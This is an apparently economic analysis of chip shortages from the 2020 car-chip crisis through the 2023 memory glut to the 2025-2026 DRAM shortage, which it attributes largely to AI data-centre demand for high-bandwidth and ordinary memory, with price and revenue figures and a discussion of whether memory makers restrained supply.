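A fall in sales grows in the same way. If sales had dropped to 90, the first firm would have ordered 70 and its supplier 10, which helps explain why the carmakers' cancellations looked so drastic to chip makers in the spring of 2020. Unlike the firms in this example, real companies can ignore a change they believe to be temporary. But chips take months to arrive, and the delay tends to make the swings worse because a firm still waiting for its first order may place another.

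### Double ordering

In the example, every firm orders only what it wants. In a shortage, companies also place duplicate or inflated orders, as some DRAM buyers probably did in 1988. Suppose ten buyers need 100 chips each and the only maker can supply 900. If they all order 100 and the maker divides its chips in proportion to the orders, each gets 90. If one of them orders 150 instead, orders total 1,050 and the maker can fill about 86% of each. That buyer gets about 129 chips, more than it needs, and the others get about 86 each.

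The other buyers have good reason to copy it. Once all ten order 150, each gets 90 again. But the maker now sees orders for 1,500 chips and a shortfall of 600, when the real shortfall is 100. It may quote longer waiting times, which frighten buyers into ordering still more. Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul compare this kind of behaviour to stress in financial markets, where a fear of running out of cash can lead everyone to hoard it.

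Many observers believed that double ordering was common. Yossi Sheffi, a supply-chain specialist at MIT, warned of "phantom orders" in The National (Sheffi 2022, *'Phantom orders', the global chip shortage and the next big recession*), and Supply Chain Digest's *Global Microchip Crisis Sewing Seeds of Recession, MIT's Yossi Sheffi Says* (2022) reported his view that over-ordering of chips was widespread. Patel and colleagues describe double and triple ordering of memory by PC makers, cloud companies and distributors, some of whom ordered years' worth of supply.

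None of them measured how many orders were false. The Commerce Department's figure of five days' stock does not rule out hoarding, because it covers the hardest chips to get. A company could order three times what it needed of those chips and still receive too little, and it may have had plenty of every other chip. The figures also exclude any hoarders who did not answer the survey.

### Cheap chips and unfinished cars

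The chips that ran short were mostly ordinary ones. The Commerce Department found the worst mismatches between supply and demand in microcontrollers, in analog chips, which handle power and radio signals, and in optoelectronic chips, which sense or emit light. Most of the manufacturing processes it named were between 40 and 250 nanometres, while the most advanced fabs of 2021 had reached 5 nanometres. These figures are labels for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

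Many of these chips cost very little. S&P Global Mobility put the value of the chips in an average car at $500 in 2020. With more than 1,000 chips in the car, that averages less than 50 cents each, and the typical chip must have cost even less because a few are expensive processors. A tenfold increase in the price of a 50-cent chip would have added $4.50 to the cost of making the car. A carmaker would have paid that to finish a vehicle worth tens of thousands of dollars.

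Prices nevertheless rose little on average. In September 2021, American producer prices for chips and other electronic components were only 1% above their long-term trend. *Supply Bottlenecks* offers two explanations. The worst shortages were in small parts of the market, where even large price increases would hardly move the average. Most chips also sell under long contracts at fixed prices, so manufacturers rationed chips by making customers wait.

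The average time between ordering a chip and receiving it rose from 12–15 weeks in 2018–2019 to a peak of nearly 26 weeks in December 2021. For car chips, the wait grew from three or four months to a year or longer. Carmakers could not quickly switch to newer chips that were easier to find, because they have to test each replacement for safety, which can take months. Igan and colleagues note that Tesla rewrote some of its software to work with whatever chips it could get.

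In September 2021, car production was 13% below its 2019 level in the United States, 33% below in Germany and 40% below in Japan. Many Japanese carmakers had kept a few months of chips in stock since the 2011 earthquake cut off their supplies. These stocks delayed their production cuts by some months but did not prevent them.

Estimates of lost vehicle production differ. AutoForecast Solutions, another research firm, counted 10.5 million lost vehicles in 2021, about a million more than S&P. The Truth About Cars' *Chip Shortage Lambasts Europe, Supply Chains Confront New Problems* (2022) questioned such counts because carmakers had begun to blame chips for delays that also had other causes. S&P compared what carmakers announced with what they had planned to build, so its estimate has the same weakness. The Chicago Fed reports that carmakers were on course to build 35 million fewer vehicles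 in 2020–2022 than they would have at the 2019 rate. S&P's estimate of 12.5 million for 2021 and 2022 is a little over a third of that shortfall, and the 2020 lockdowns account for much of the rest.

During the shortage, some carmakers put the chips they had into their most profitable models, stopped offering discounts and raised prices. S&P notes that profits at some companies rose even though they sold fewer cars.

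### Memory during the pandemic

The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021) says that carmakers mainly lacked logic chips, which process information. A lack of memory chips did not stop the car factories, and the Commerce Department did not list memory among the products in the shortest supply.

Demand for DRAM rose with sales of PCs and servers, and memory makers were cautious after the slump of 2018–2019. Patel and colleagues write that memory makers preferred moving existing fabs to newer process nodes to building many new ones. But the contract price of a common 8-gigabit PC memory chip rose only a little over 40% between the end of 2020 and the summer of 2021, less than half the rise of the 2016–2018 boom.

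DRAM prices started to fall in the autumn of 2021, while waiting times for other chips were still getting longer. The other shortages may have helped lower DRAM prices, because PC makers that couldn't get a cheap power chip couldn't finish a computer and didn't need memory for it. DRAM makers could also add supply by moving to newer nodes. Microcontroller makers gain much less from such a move, because their customers have tested and approved a specific chip made on a specific process.

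Memory had a fairly ordinary upturn during the pandemic, despite the extraordinary shortage of other chips. Comparing DRAM prices in 2026 with those in 2021 therefore means comparing them with one of the milder parts of the earlier episode.

### From shortage to memory glut

People who had bought a laptop in 2020 did not need another in 2022. High inflation also left them with less to spend, and worldwide PC shipments fell by about 16% that year. PC and phone makers had more memory than they could use and cut their orders, much as the firms do in the second month of the bullwhip example. Memory makers could not respond quickly, so the chips piled up.

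In the first quarter of 2023 there were 31 weeks' worth of memory in stock, which Hutcheson calls "massive". By the autumn, the price of an 8-gigabit chip had fallen by more than two-thirds, from a peak of about $4.10 in 2021 to about $1.30. The price fell by a slightly larger percentage than in 2018–2019, and the fall lasted about twice as long.

All three big DRAM makers lost money. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it made a net loss of $5.8 billion. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, or about $6 billion. Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won, though that includes non-memory chips. These figures also cover flash memory, which was in an even worse glut than DRAM.

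Memory makers cut back one after another. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. The next month Micron announced that it would start about 20% fewer wafers. Samsung, the largest, waited until April 2023 to announce a "meaningful" cut in memory production. By waiting, it could hope to gain customers while its rivals bore the cost of supporting prices.

If 10 weeks' worth of stock is normal, the industry had 21 weeks too much. A maker whose output had matched its sales could cut production by 20% and remove a fifth of a week's stock each week, but would need about two years to clear the excess. According to Hutcheson, stocks were back to normal by 2024, so the makers must have cut production more deeply, sold much more, or both. The cuts in investment also left them with less capacity when AI companies began buying memory on a large scale.

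Carmakers were still short of chips during the first part of this glut. In 2022, while shops struggled to sell laptops, the lack of chips kept carmakers from building another 3 million vehicles. A DRAM fab cannot readily make microcontrollers, and a phone chip may not survive in an engine. Some chip makers moved capacity to car chips as phone and PC companies ordered less, and deliveries became more predictable. In July 2023, S&P declared the shortage mostly over for carmakers, although they still could not buy enough of several kinds of chip.

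### What governments did

At first, governments mostly collected information and brought companies together. The US government held meetings between chip makers and their customers and set up an early warning system for COVID closures at electronics plants abroad. By January 2022 it had also sent more than 385 million vaccine doses to other countries, which may have helped some of those plants stay open. The Commerce Department said its work with industry had helped ease the crisis but did not estimate how much.

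The US government's main response to the lack of fabs was the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The law provided $52 billion to support chip making in the United States, whose share of world capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. About $2 billion of that was for mature-node chips, the kind carmakers were short of. Because fabs cost $10 billion or more, the Chicago Fed doubted that this would be enough to bring about large-scale production.

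The CHIPS Act came too late to relieve the shortage. The Chicago Fed estimated that new capacity would take three to five years, so a plant started on the day the act was signed would have produced little before the second half of 2025. The government announced its first award under the act in December 2023, to a plant that makes chips for military aircraft. By then S&P had declared the car-chip shortage mostly over, and memory makers were cutting production because they had too much to sell.

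Other governments were not much quicker. The European Union's Chips Act came into force in September 2023. Japan helped pay for a TSMC fab in Kumamoto that makes mature chips of the kind used in cars and cameras. This matched the shortage more closely, but the fab did not begin mass production until the end of 2024.

Companies had begun to invest before the CHIPS Act passed. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected the chip industry to spend close to $150 billion on plant and equipment in 2021, up from a previous annual record of no more than $115 billion. Companies may have spent some of that money because they expected subsidies. But the big new American projects, such as Intel's in Ohio and TSMC's in Arizona, were for advanced chips and could have done little to help a carmaker waiting for a 50-cent microcontroller.

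## Why AI data centres ran memory short

By the end of 2023 the memory makers had lost billions of dollars and cut their investment, just as AI companies started buying processors that need a lot of DRAM. These purchases first caused a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By early 2026 nearly every kind of memory was scarce, partly because HBM takes up an unusually large amount of factory space and partly because AI data centres also buy ordinary DRAM and flash.

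### What AI systems keep in memory

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read weights from memory for each token. At two bytes per weight, a small model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes, about as much memory as an ordinary laptop has. The leading models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026). A model with a trillion weights would fill 2,000 gigabytes.

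The processors also need to read this memory quickly. Suppose a model uses 500 gigabytes of weights for each token and writes 50 tokens a second. Its processors would have to read 25,000 gigabytes every second, far more than ordinary DRAM modules on a nearby circuit board can deliver. Moving the data also takes more energy than the calculations, so engineers want the memory as close to the processors as possible.

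A data centre can read the weights once and use them for many customers at the same time, but each conversation also needs its own stored context. The model saves intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Suppose a model has 80 layers and saves 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. One token then takes about a third of a megabyte, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, takes 33 gigabytes. A hundred such conversations take 3,300 gigabytes, more than the trillion weights do.

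AI companies need more memory as they gain customers and those customers give the models longer documents. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the AI processor company Nvidia, said at a trade show that "an HBM is no longer large enough" and described context as the new bottleneck. Engineers can save memory by storing each number in fewer bits, but they often use the freed memory to run a larger model.

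### How HBM uses up wafers

To make HBM, a manufacturer puts tiny vertical connections through each DRAM chip, stacks the chips, and mounts the stack beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon. Burch writes that HBM moves data about ten times as fast as ordinary DRAM and uses less energy per bit.

HBM needs more silicon than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. The vertical connections between its stacked chips, and their circuits, take up space that an ordinary chip would use for memory cells. Stacking also wastes chips, because one fault can ruin a stack of good ones. If each layer of a 12-high stack has a 98% chance of working, only 78% of the stacks will work. With 16 layers, that falls to 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because manufacturers keep theirs secret and can repair some faults. If HBM took twice the area per bit and a third of it was wasted, each usable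 bit would need three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM.

In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra also put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5, the current standard for computers and servers, at 3 to 1, and said it would rise with each generation of HBM. Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, an automated summary of a Micron call in June 2025, gives a ratio above 3 and moving towards 4 for HBM4, the newest generation. In June 2026 Micron's figure was still "more than three times", according to S&P Global (2026). The ratios at Samsung and SK Hynix may differ somewhat.

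Suppose a maker processes 100 wafers a month and gets one unit of ordinary DRAM from each. It then moves 20 of the wafers to HBM.

| | Before | After, at 3 to 1 | After, at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| HBM | 0 | 6.7 | 5 |
| All DRAM | 100 | 86.7 | 85 |

The supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 20% and the total number of bits by about 13%, even though the fab is still running at full capacity. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier, losing 20% of supply would raise the price of ordinary DRAM by about 50%, even if demand from phone and laptop makers did not grow. To make the HBM without cutting supply to other customers, the maker would need a fab 20% larger.

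CSIS expects that a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2027. If a gigabyte of HBM takes up as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, the area needed for that processor's memory could instead make enough DRAM for 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Newer process nodes were putting more bits on each wafer, so real supply did not shrink as it does in the example. If the maker in the example also got 10% more bits per wafer, its output of ordinary DRAM would fall by only 12%. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by around 20% in 2026, about as fast as in 2017. Prices were rising steeply while shipments grew, so demand must have been the main cause of the shortage in the overall DRAM market.

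Between September and November 2025, Micron shipped fewer bits of memory to phone and PC makers than in the previous quarter, but its revenue from them rose by 13%. It shipped more to cloud companies in the same three months. For phone and PC makers, the growth of data centres had much the same effect as a cut in supply.

### How the shortage spread

In March 2025, Mehrotra was already telling investors that HBM and data-centre demand were "constraining non-HBM DRAM supply", according to a MarketBeat transcript (2025). Few people outside the industry noticed, because most customers still had adequate stocks.

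Older chips ran short early. Makers were phasing out DDR4, the previous standard, and the equivalent low-power memory for phones, and by June 2025 Micron was reporting some shortages of both. A circuit board designed for DDR4 cannot take DDR5, so companies that still needed DDR4 were in a similar position to buyers of the 256-kilobit chip in 1988. Carmakers and industrial customers still wanted enough of these older chips that Micron invested in making them for longer at its Virginia plant.

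When Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade their fabs, cheaper manufacturers usually buy the old machines and keep making memory with them. Burch reports that the Korean companies began storing the machines instead of selling them, because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached firms with ties to China. This probably made older types of memory scarcer, though Burch does not estimate by how much.

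Burch also thinks that uncertainty about American tariffs led buyers to keep smaller safety stocks in the summer of 2025. Micron, however, said in June that a few customers were buying early to avoid the tariffs. DRAM stocks fell from nine and a half weeks' supply in July to three weeks' by early December.

Demand changed most sharply in the autumn of 2025, when the hyperscalers were settling their budgets for 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were on course to spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Within three months Micron raised its forecast for growth in 2025 server sales from 10% to the high teens, and its forecast for growth in DRAM demand from the high teens to the low twenties. By then memory makers could not build new fabs in time for 2026.

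Much of the new demand was for ordinary memory. Each of Nvidia's two-processor GB200 boards has 480 gigabytes of low-power DRAM, as much as 40 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Data-centre operators like this type because it uses about a third as much power as standard server memory. They also needed more standard servers and large memory modules. In its 2025 financial year, Micron earned $10 billion from HBM, large server modules and low-power server DRAM, more than five times as much as the year before, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

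Flash memory became scarce for a similar reason. Data centres were buying more solid-state drives while memory makers were giving factory space to DRAM. Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would switch some flash production in its Korean fabs to DRAM. The following summer, Micron said that across the industry HBM was taking space from ordinary DRAM, and DRAM as a whole was taking space from flash, according to Moomoo's transcript, *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

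Consumer products also added to demand. In the third quarter of 2025, 59% of flagship phones shipped with 12 gigabytes of DRAM, more than twice the share a year earlier. PC sales were growing because the approaching end of Microsoft's support for Windows 10 gave many people a reason to replace their computers. These increases were small compared with the growth in data centres, but they meant that phone and PC makers needed more memory just as they began to receive less.

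Buyers then started ordering extra memory to protect themselves. Reuters reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had placed open-ended orders for as much memory as suppliers could deliver, whatever the price. Lenovo's finance chief, Winston Cheng, said in November 2025 that the company was holding about 50% more memory than normal because it expected prices to rise. The data do not show how much of the shortage this extra buying caused.

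### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". SK Group (2025), the parent of SK Hynix, said this was the most OpenAI might need and more than twice the industry's HBM capacity. The companies had not yet agreed how much SK Hynix would supply.

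The 900,000 wafers were a production target and not a binding order, according to Jie (2026) in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*. Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said that OpenAI was seeking 900,000 wafers in 2029. Samsung and SK Hynix could process about 1.3 million wafers a month between them in February 2026, so an immediate order of that size would have taken nearly 70% of their capacity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* put the 900,000 wafers at around 40% of world output. Many later articles repeated that figure, and some treated it as memory that OpenAI had already bought.

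There is little public evidence of what OpenAI has bought since. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) states that Samsung is reportedly supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom AI chip, but gives no quantity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Samsung and SK executives in Korea at the end of October 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that neither company announced a new memory deal afterwards.

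OpenAI's data centres may also be getting memory through suppliers such as Broadcom, which develops custom chips with OpenAI. Broadcom and Nvidia were among the American companies that signed supply agreements worth $950 billion with Samsung and SK Hynix in July 2026, according to Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips*. The size of those agreements suggests the demand for AI memory was real, even though OpenAI's own letters did not commit it to buy.

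The letters could still have raised prices in 2025. A phone maker that read about a customer wanting 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early, as small computer makers did after the Sumitomo explosion in 1993. Burch writes that the announcement pushed up the price of every kind of memory. But the hyperscalers were planning for 2026 in the same weeks, so it's hard to know how much of the increase the letters caused.

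Burch also argues that OpenAI asked for much more memory than it needs. A 10-gigawatt Stargate system would contain about 3 million GB200 boards, which Burch estimates would take about 3 million wafers. At 900,000 wafers a month, OpenAI would receive 10.8 million in a year. Burch also gives a figure of about half a wafer per board, which would lower the need to 1.5 million wafers and make the excess even larger.

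This comparison treats a target for about 2029 as if it were a signed contract. It also assumes that processors in 2029 will need no more memory than those in 2025, and it leaves out any other data centres OpenAI may want by then. The calculation is better evidence that the 900,000 figure was extremely ambitious than that OpenAI has been hoarding memory.

Burch raises the possibility that AI companies are cornering the memory supply to stop people from running models on their own phones and laptops, since doing so would reduce demand for paid AI services. Burch offers no direct evidence that any company intended this. The strategy would be expensive, because OpenAI would have to pay for memory it did not use while its competitors benefited equally without paying. Burch accepts that planning for future growth is the simpler explanation.

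### How much memory goes to data centres

The two CSIS articles estimate data centres' share of all memory chips in 2026, one at between 50% and 70% and the other at roughly 70%. Both estimates include flash, and neither article states whether the share is measured in bits, wafers or money.

Data centres' share of DRAM depends on whether it is measured in wafers, bits or revenue. Suppose that of 100 DRAM wafers, 20 become HBM, 30 become ordinary server memory and 50 go to phones, PCs and everything else. Data centres then use half the wafers. If an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer, data centres get only 42% of the bits. If HBM also sells for four times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM, data centres account for 53% of the revenue.

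Micron's accounts are a useful check for one company. The table covers its four divisions from September to November 2025 and shows how each division's gross margin changed from the previous quarter.

| Division | Share of revenue | Bits shipped | Gross margin | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 39% | up | 66% | +6 points |
| Other data centres | 17% | up | 51% | +10 points |
| Phones and PCs | 31% | down | 54% | +17 points |
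| Cars and embedded devices | 13% | up | 45% | +14 points |

Micron's two data-centre divisions brought in 56% of its revenue. Their share was rising, and the second had grown by 51% in one quarter, so data centres could plausibly account for 60% or even 70% of the memory industry's revenue in 2026. Their share of the bits sold is probably smaller. Not all of this memory is for AI, because data centres also run websites, company databases and other ordinary software.

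HBM alone takes a much smaller share. If 900,000 wafers a month were about 40% of world output, the total was about 2.25 million. SK Group's statement implies that the industry's HBM capacity in late 2025 was below 450,000 wafers a month, or less than a fifth of the total. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cites a figure of about 160,000 for SK Hynix, one of the largest HBM makers. With HBM needing three times as many wafers per bit, a fifth of the wafers would supply less than 8% of the bits, so most of the memory data centres were buying must have been of other kinds.

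### Ordinary DRAM becomes as profitable as HBM

The usual explanation for the shortage is that makers prefer to produce HBM because it earns more. This was a good explanation in 2024 and for much of 2025, but it weakened as ordinary DRAM prices rose.

A memory maker deciding how to use a wafer has to compare what the whole wafer would bring in as HBM and as ordinary DRAM. If a wafer yields three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, HBM must sell for more than three times as much per bit to bring in more money. At four times the price per bit, a wafer of HBM would bring in a third more than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. If the price of ordinary DRAM then tripled while the price of HBM stayed the same, the HBM wafer would bring in less than half as much as the DRAM wafer, and it would still cost more to make.

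By September 2025, tight supply had "significantly strengthened the profitability" of Micron's DRAM other than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to AllMind AI's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. In the following quarter, the gap in gross margin between its cloud division, which sells HBM, and its phone and PC division narrowed from about 23 percentage points to 12. By December, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM output, so later increases in ordinary DRAM prices would not have raised its income from those contracts.

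Micron's company-wide gross margin was 87% in the quarter that ended around the start of September 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Its cloud division's margin had been 66% in late 2025. If HBM was still selling at roughly late-2025 prices, Micron must have been earning a margin above 87% on much of its other memory.

The makers then had a strong profit motive to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, but their public statements suggest they kept expanding HBM. In June 2026 Micron was increasing its HBM4 output about twice as fast as it had for the previous generation. By the end of October Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027. SK Hynix said signed contracts and continuing negotiations effectively accounted for its production through 2029, and its head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some makers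 may have quietly moved a few lines back to ordinary DRAM, but there was no large public reversal.

Contracts are probably the main reason. A company that has promised HBM to Nvidia can't easily sell the same wafers to a laptop maker, and it could lose orders for years if it broke the promise. It has also paid for stacking and testing equipment that ordinary DRAM doesn't need. The difference in profit may not last either, since TrendForce expects the average HBM price to more than double in 2027, partly because more of the output will be expensive HBM4.

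HBM therefore still reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM, but its higher profit no longer explains why ordinary DRAM is short. In the 100-wafer example, moving all the HBM wafers back would raise the output of ordinary DRAM by a quarter. That would greatly help phone makers, but many of the extra chips would go to servers, because data centres were short of ordinary DRAM too. By 2026 the industry did not have enough factory space to meet demand for both products, so shifting wafers between them would mostly have moved the shortage from one group of customers to another.

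### Whether the makers are holding back

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and CSIS gives their share as 95% in its other article. The HBM market is even more concentrated, and Samsung and SK Hynix hold 83% of it, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Sam Altman a Samsung vezetőivel tárgyalt* (2026). That leaves at most 17% for Micron. Given the small number of suppliers, the history of price-fixing and the high margins, it isn't surprising that buyers accuse the makers of keeping memory scarce on purpose, as the June 2026 lawsuit does.

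A memory consultant told Burch that the price rises were "literally free money", because the makers had built no new factories and were being paid twice as much. Micron's spending plans partly support this complaint. In December 2025 it raised its planned investment for the financial year by only 11%, from $18 billion to about $20 billion, although its revenue was 57% higher than a year before. It expected revenue of $18.7 billion in the next quarter alone, almost as much as it planned to invest in the whole year.

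When CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, asked Micron about this apparent caution, its finance chief, Mark Murphy, replied that the main limit was cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand, according to Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Micron’s Q4 Earnings Call*. More money would not have produced many more chips in 2026, because a maker without room for new machines has to put up a building first. A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion. Micron has also blamed a shortage of skilled construction workers, slow permits, the need for more electricity and the smaller gain in bits from each new process node.

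In reply, the makers also point to past losses in what Fortune (2026) describes as historically the "most brutally cyclical corner" of the chip business. A company that lost money in the last glut could sensibly have built less in 2023 and 2024 without any agreement with its competitors. It would have had to start a fab in those years to have it producing in 2026.

These replies are convincing about output in 2026. If the makers had been withholding finished chips, stocks should have grown, but DRAM stocks fell by about 80% in the year to December 2025. Micron was also bringing forward equipment orders and working to get more output from its existing fabs. The old machines that the Korean makers kept in storage are the best example of unused capacity, but fear of American trade restrictions is a reasonable explanation for storing them.

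The replies are weaker on how much the makers should build for later years. Suppose a maker with a third of the market increases its output by 10%, which raises world supply by 3.3%. With elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.3 for demand, the price falls by about 8%, so the maker sells 10% more memory for less than 1% more revenue. If the market were split among twenty equal makers and one of them expanded by 10%, the price would fall by only a little over 1%, and that maker's revenue would rise by nearly 9%.

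Three companies that each understood this could all build cautiously without any illegal agreement, and their customers would still pay more. Caution helps them less over several years, because buyers respond more to price and a cautious maker may lose customers to one that builds more.

The makers also oppose government help for buyers. In June 2026 a group of American trade associations asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage, and CSIS reports that industry groups want officials to make sure existing capacity reaches companies that sell to consumers. Apple wants permission to use Chinese memory in some products. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron answered that intervention could "distort" the market and worsen the shortage. An order to supply phone makers first would take memory from data centres without adding any. But the makers' objection to Chinese competitors is harder to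 separate from their own interests, since more Chinese memory would give American buyers more supply and lower the price all three companies receive.

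## Prices, rationing and losses in the 2026 shortage

Between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the average price of DRAM rose about fourfold. Memory makers increased shipments but sent most of the extra supply to data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, phone and PC makers were shipping about a fifth fewer devices than a year earlier.

### Contract prices and revenue since mid-2025

Forecasters badly underestimated the first big price rise. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. At the end of October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23%. A month later the forecast was 45–50%, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025).

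The table shows TrendForce's last forecast for each quarter and the revenue DRAM makers then earned. The figures come from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), I-Connect007, Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026), TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

| Quarter | Forecast rise in ordinary DRAM contract prices | DRAM revenue | Change in revenue |
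|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | $41.4 billion | +31% |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | $53.6 billion | +29% |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | $97.0 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | $154.7 billion | +60% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – | – |

TrendForce put the actual rise in contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 at 93–98%. Revenue grew more slowly because it includes HBM, whose contract prices were falling. SK Hynix, which sells the most HBM relative to its size, had the slowest revenue growth of the three big makers in both the first and second quarters.

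Price increases became much smaller after June. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) gave two reasons for expecting this. Makers of PCs and phones were close to the most they could afford, and any given increase is a smaller percentage of a higher price. The second reason can't explain much of the slowdown, because the increase also shrank in absolute terms. If the price at the end of 2025 was 100, the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges take it to about 196, 314 and 362 in the next three quarters, so the increase fell from about 118 in the second quarter to 48 in the third.

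### How much the average price rose

In November Counterpoint Research, which also tracks the memory market, reported that third-quarter DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier. TrendForce's figures show a similar increase of 365%, from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion.

Counterpoint also found that the number of bits shipped had grown by about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same report, gives the 4% as growth since the previous quarter. Revenue was 4.69 times its level of a year before. Because the two figures cover different periods, dividing 4.69 by 1.04, which gives 4.5, does not show how much the average price rose over the year.

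Calculating how much prices rose over the year requires the growth in shipments over the same period. If shipments grew by 20%, as Micron expected for 2026, the average price in the third quarter was 3.9 times the price a year earlier. If they grew by only 10%, it was 4.3 times. About 4 times is therefore a better estimate than 4.5. Either way, higher prices accounted for nearly all the growth in revenue.

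The price rise is easier to calculate for flash memory, because Choi (2026), *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, gives Counterpoint's yearly figures for both revenue and shipments. Revenue rose by around 400% and shipments by 14%, so the average price was about 4.4 times as high as a year earlier. Flash has had less attention than DRAM, but its price rose by a similar amount.

Counterpoint put the average DRAM price in the third quarter at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Server memory cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the 2018 boom. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said in October that prices had climbed to about $2 from an earlier 20 to 30 cents, which would be a sevenfold to tenfold rise. A fourfold rise to $1.90 implies that the price was nearly 50 cents in the summer of 2025, so Hwang was probably comparing with an earlier low or leaving out HBM.

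Revenue growth differed widely between kinds of DRAM. In the year to the third quarter, revenue rose by 500% for DDR, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, and by nearly 400% for low-power DRAM, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Revenue from HBM, the memory designed for AI processors, nearly doubled. If that is also a yearly figure, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell by more than half. HBM was cheaper in the second quarter than a year before, mainly because of price cuts on an ageing generation, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Laptop memory prices soared during the same period.

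### Old chips, shop prices and the comparison with 2007

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a standard part in new PCs, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, from the previous generation, reached $27.50 in October. That was 21 times its price of about $1.30 in the glut of 2023 and nearly seven times its pandemic peak of about $4.10 in 2021.

Older-generation memory cost more per gigabit than the new kind, $3.44 against $3.00, because the big makers were phasing it out faster than some customers could switch. Prices of DDR3, which is older still, also rose sharply. These prices were very profitable for Nanya and Winbond, two Taiwanese companies that still make such chips. Nanya's quarterly DRAM revenue rose from $970 million at the end of 2025 to nearly $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Winbond's grew fivefold.

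Both chips cost far more per gigabit than Counterpoint's average of $1.90, which covers every buyer and every kind of DRAM. Many large customers must therefore have been paying much less than the PC benchmark prices. Some had long-term agreements that limited the price, and Micron had agreed on its 2026 HBM prices before most of the increase.

In December 2026, 32 gigabytes of DDR5 cost from about €490 in German shops, according to *RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026). A German index put DDR5 shop prices at about six times their July 2025 level, which implies that a similar kit cost roughly €80 then. At September's contract price, the sixteen 16-gigabit chips in the kit would alone cost $768, more than the whole kit sold for. Module makers may have been using up stock they had bought earlier, or buying cheaper Chinese chips. In any case, the price of one benchmark chip is a poor guide to what a particular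 customer pays.

In August the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts showing that a gigabyte of memory costs as much as it did in 2007, which TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026) describes as the loss of two decades of progress. An ordinary computer had only one or two gigabytes in 2007, so the memory for a laptop with 16 gigabytes would cost several times as much as a typical laptop's memory did then.

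TechSpot does not say whether Lemire adjusted the prices for inflation. American consumer prices have risen by more than half since 2007, so memory at its 2007 dollar price would still be at least a third cheaper in real terms.

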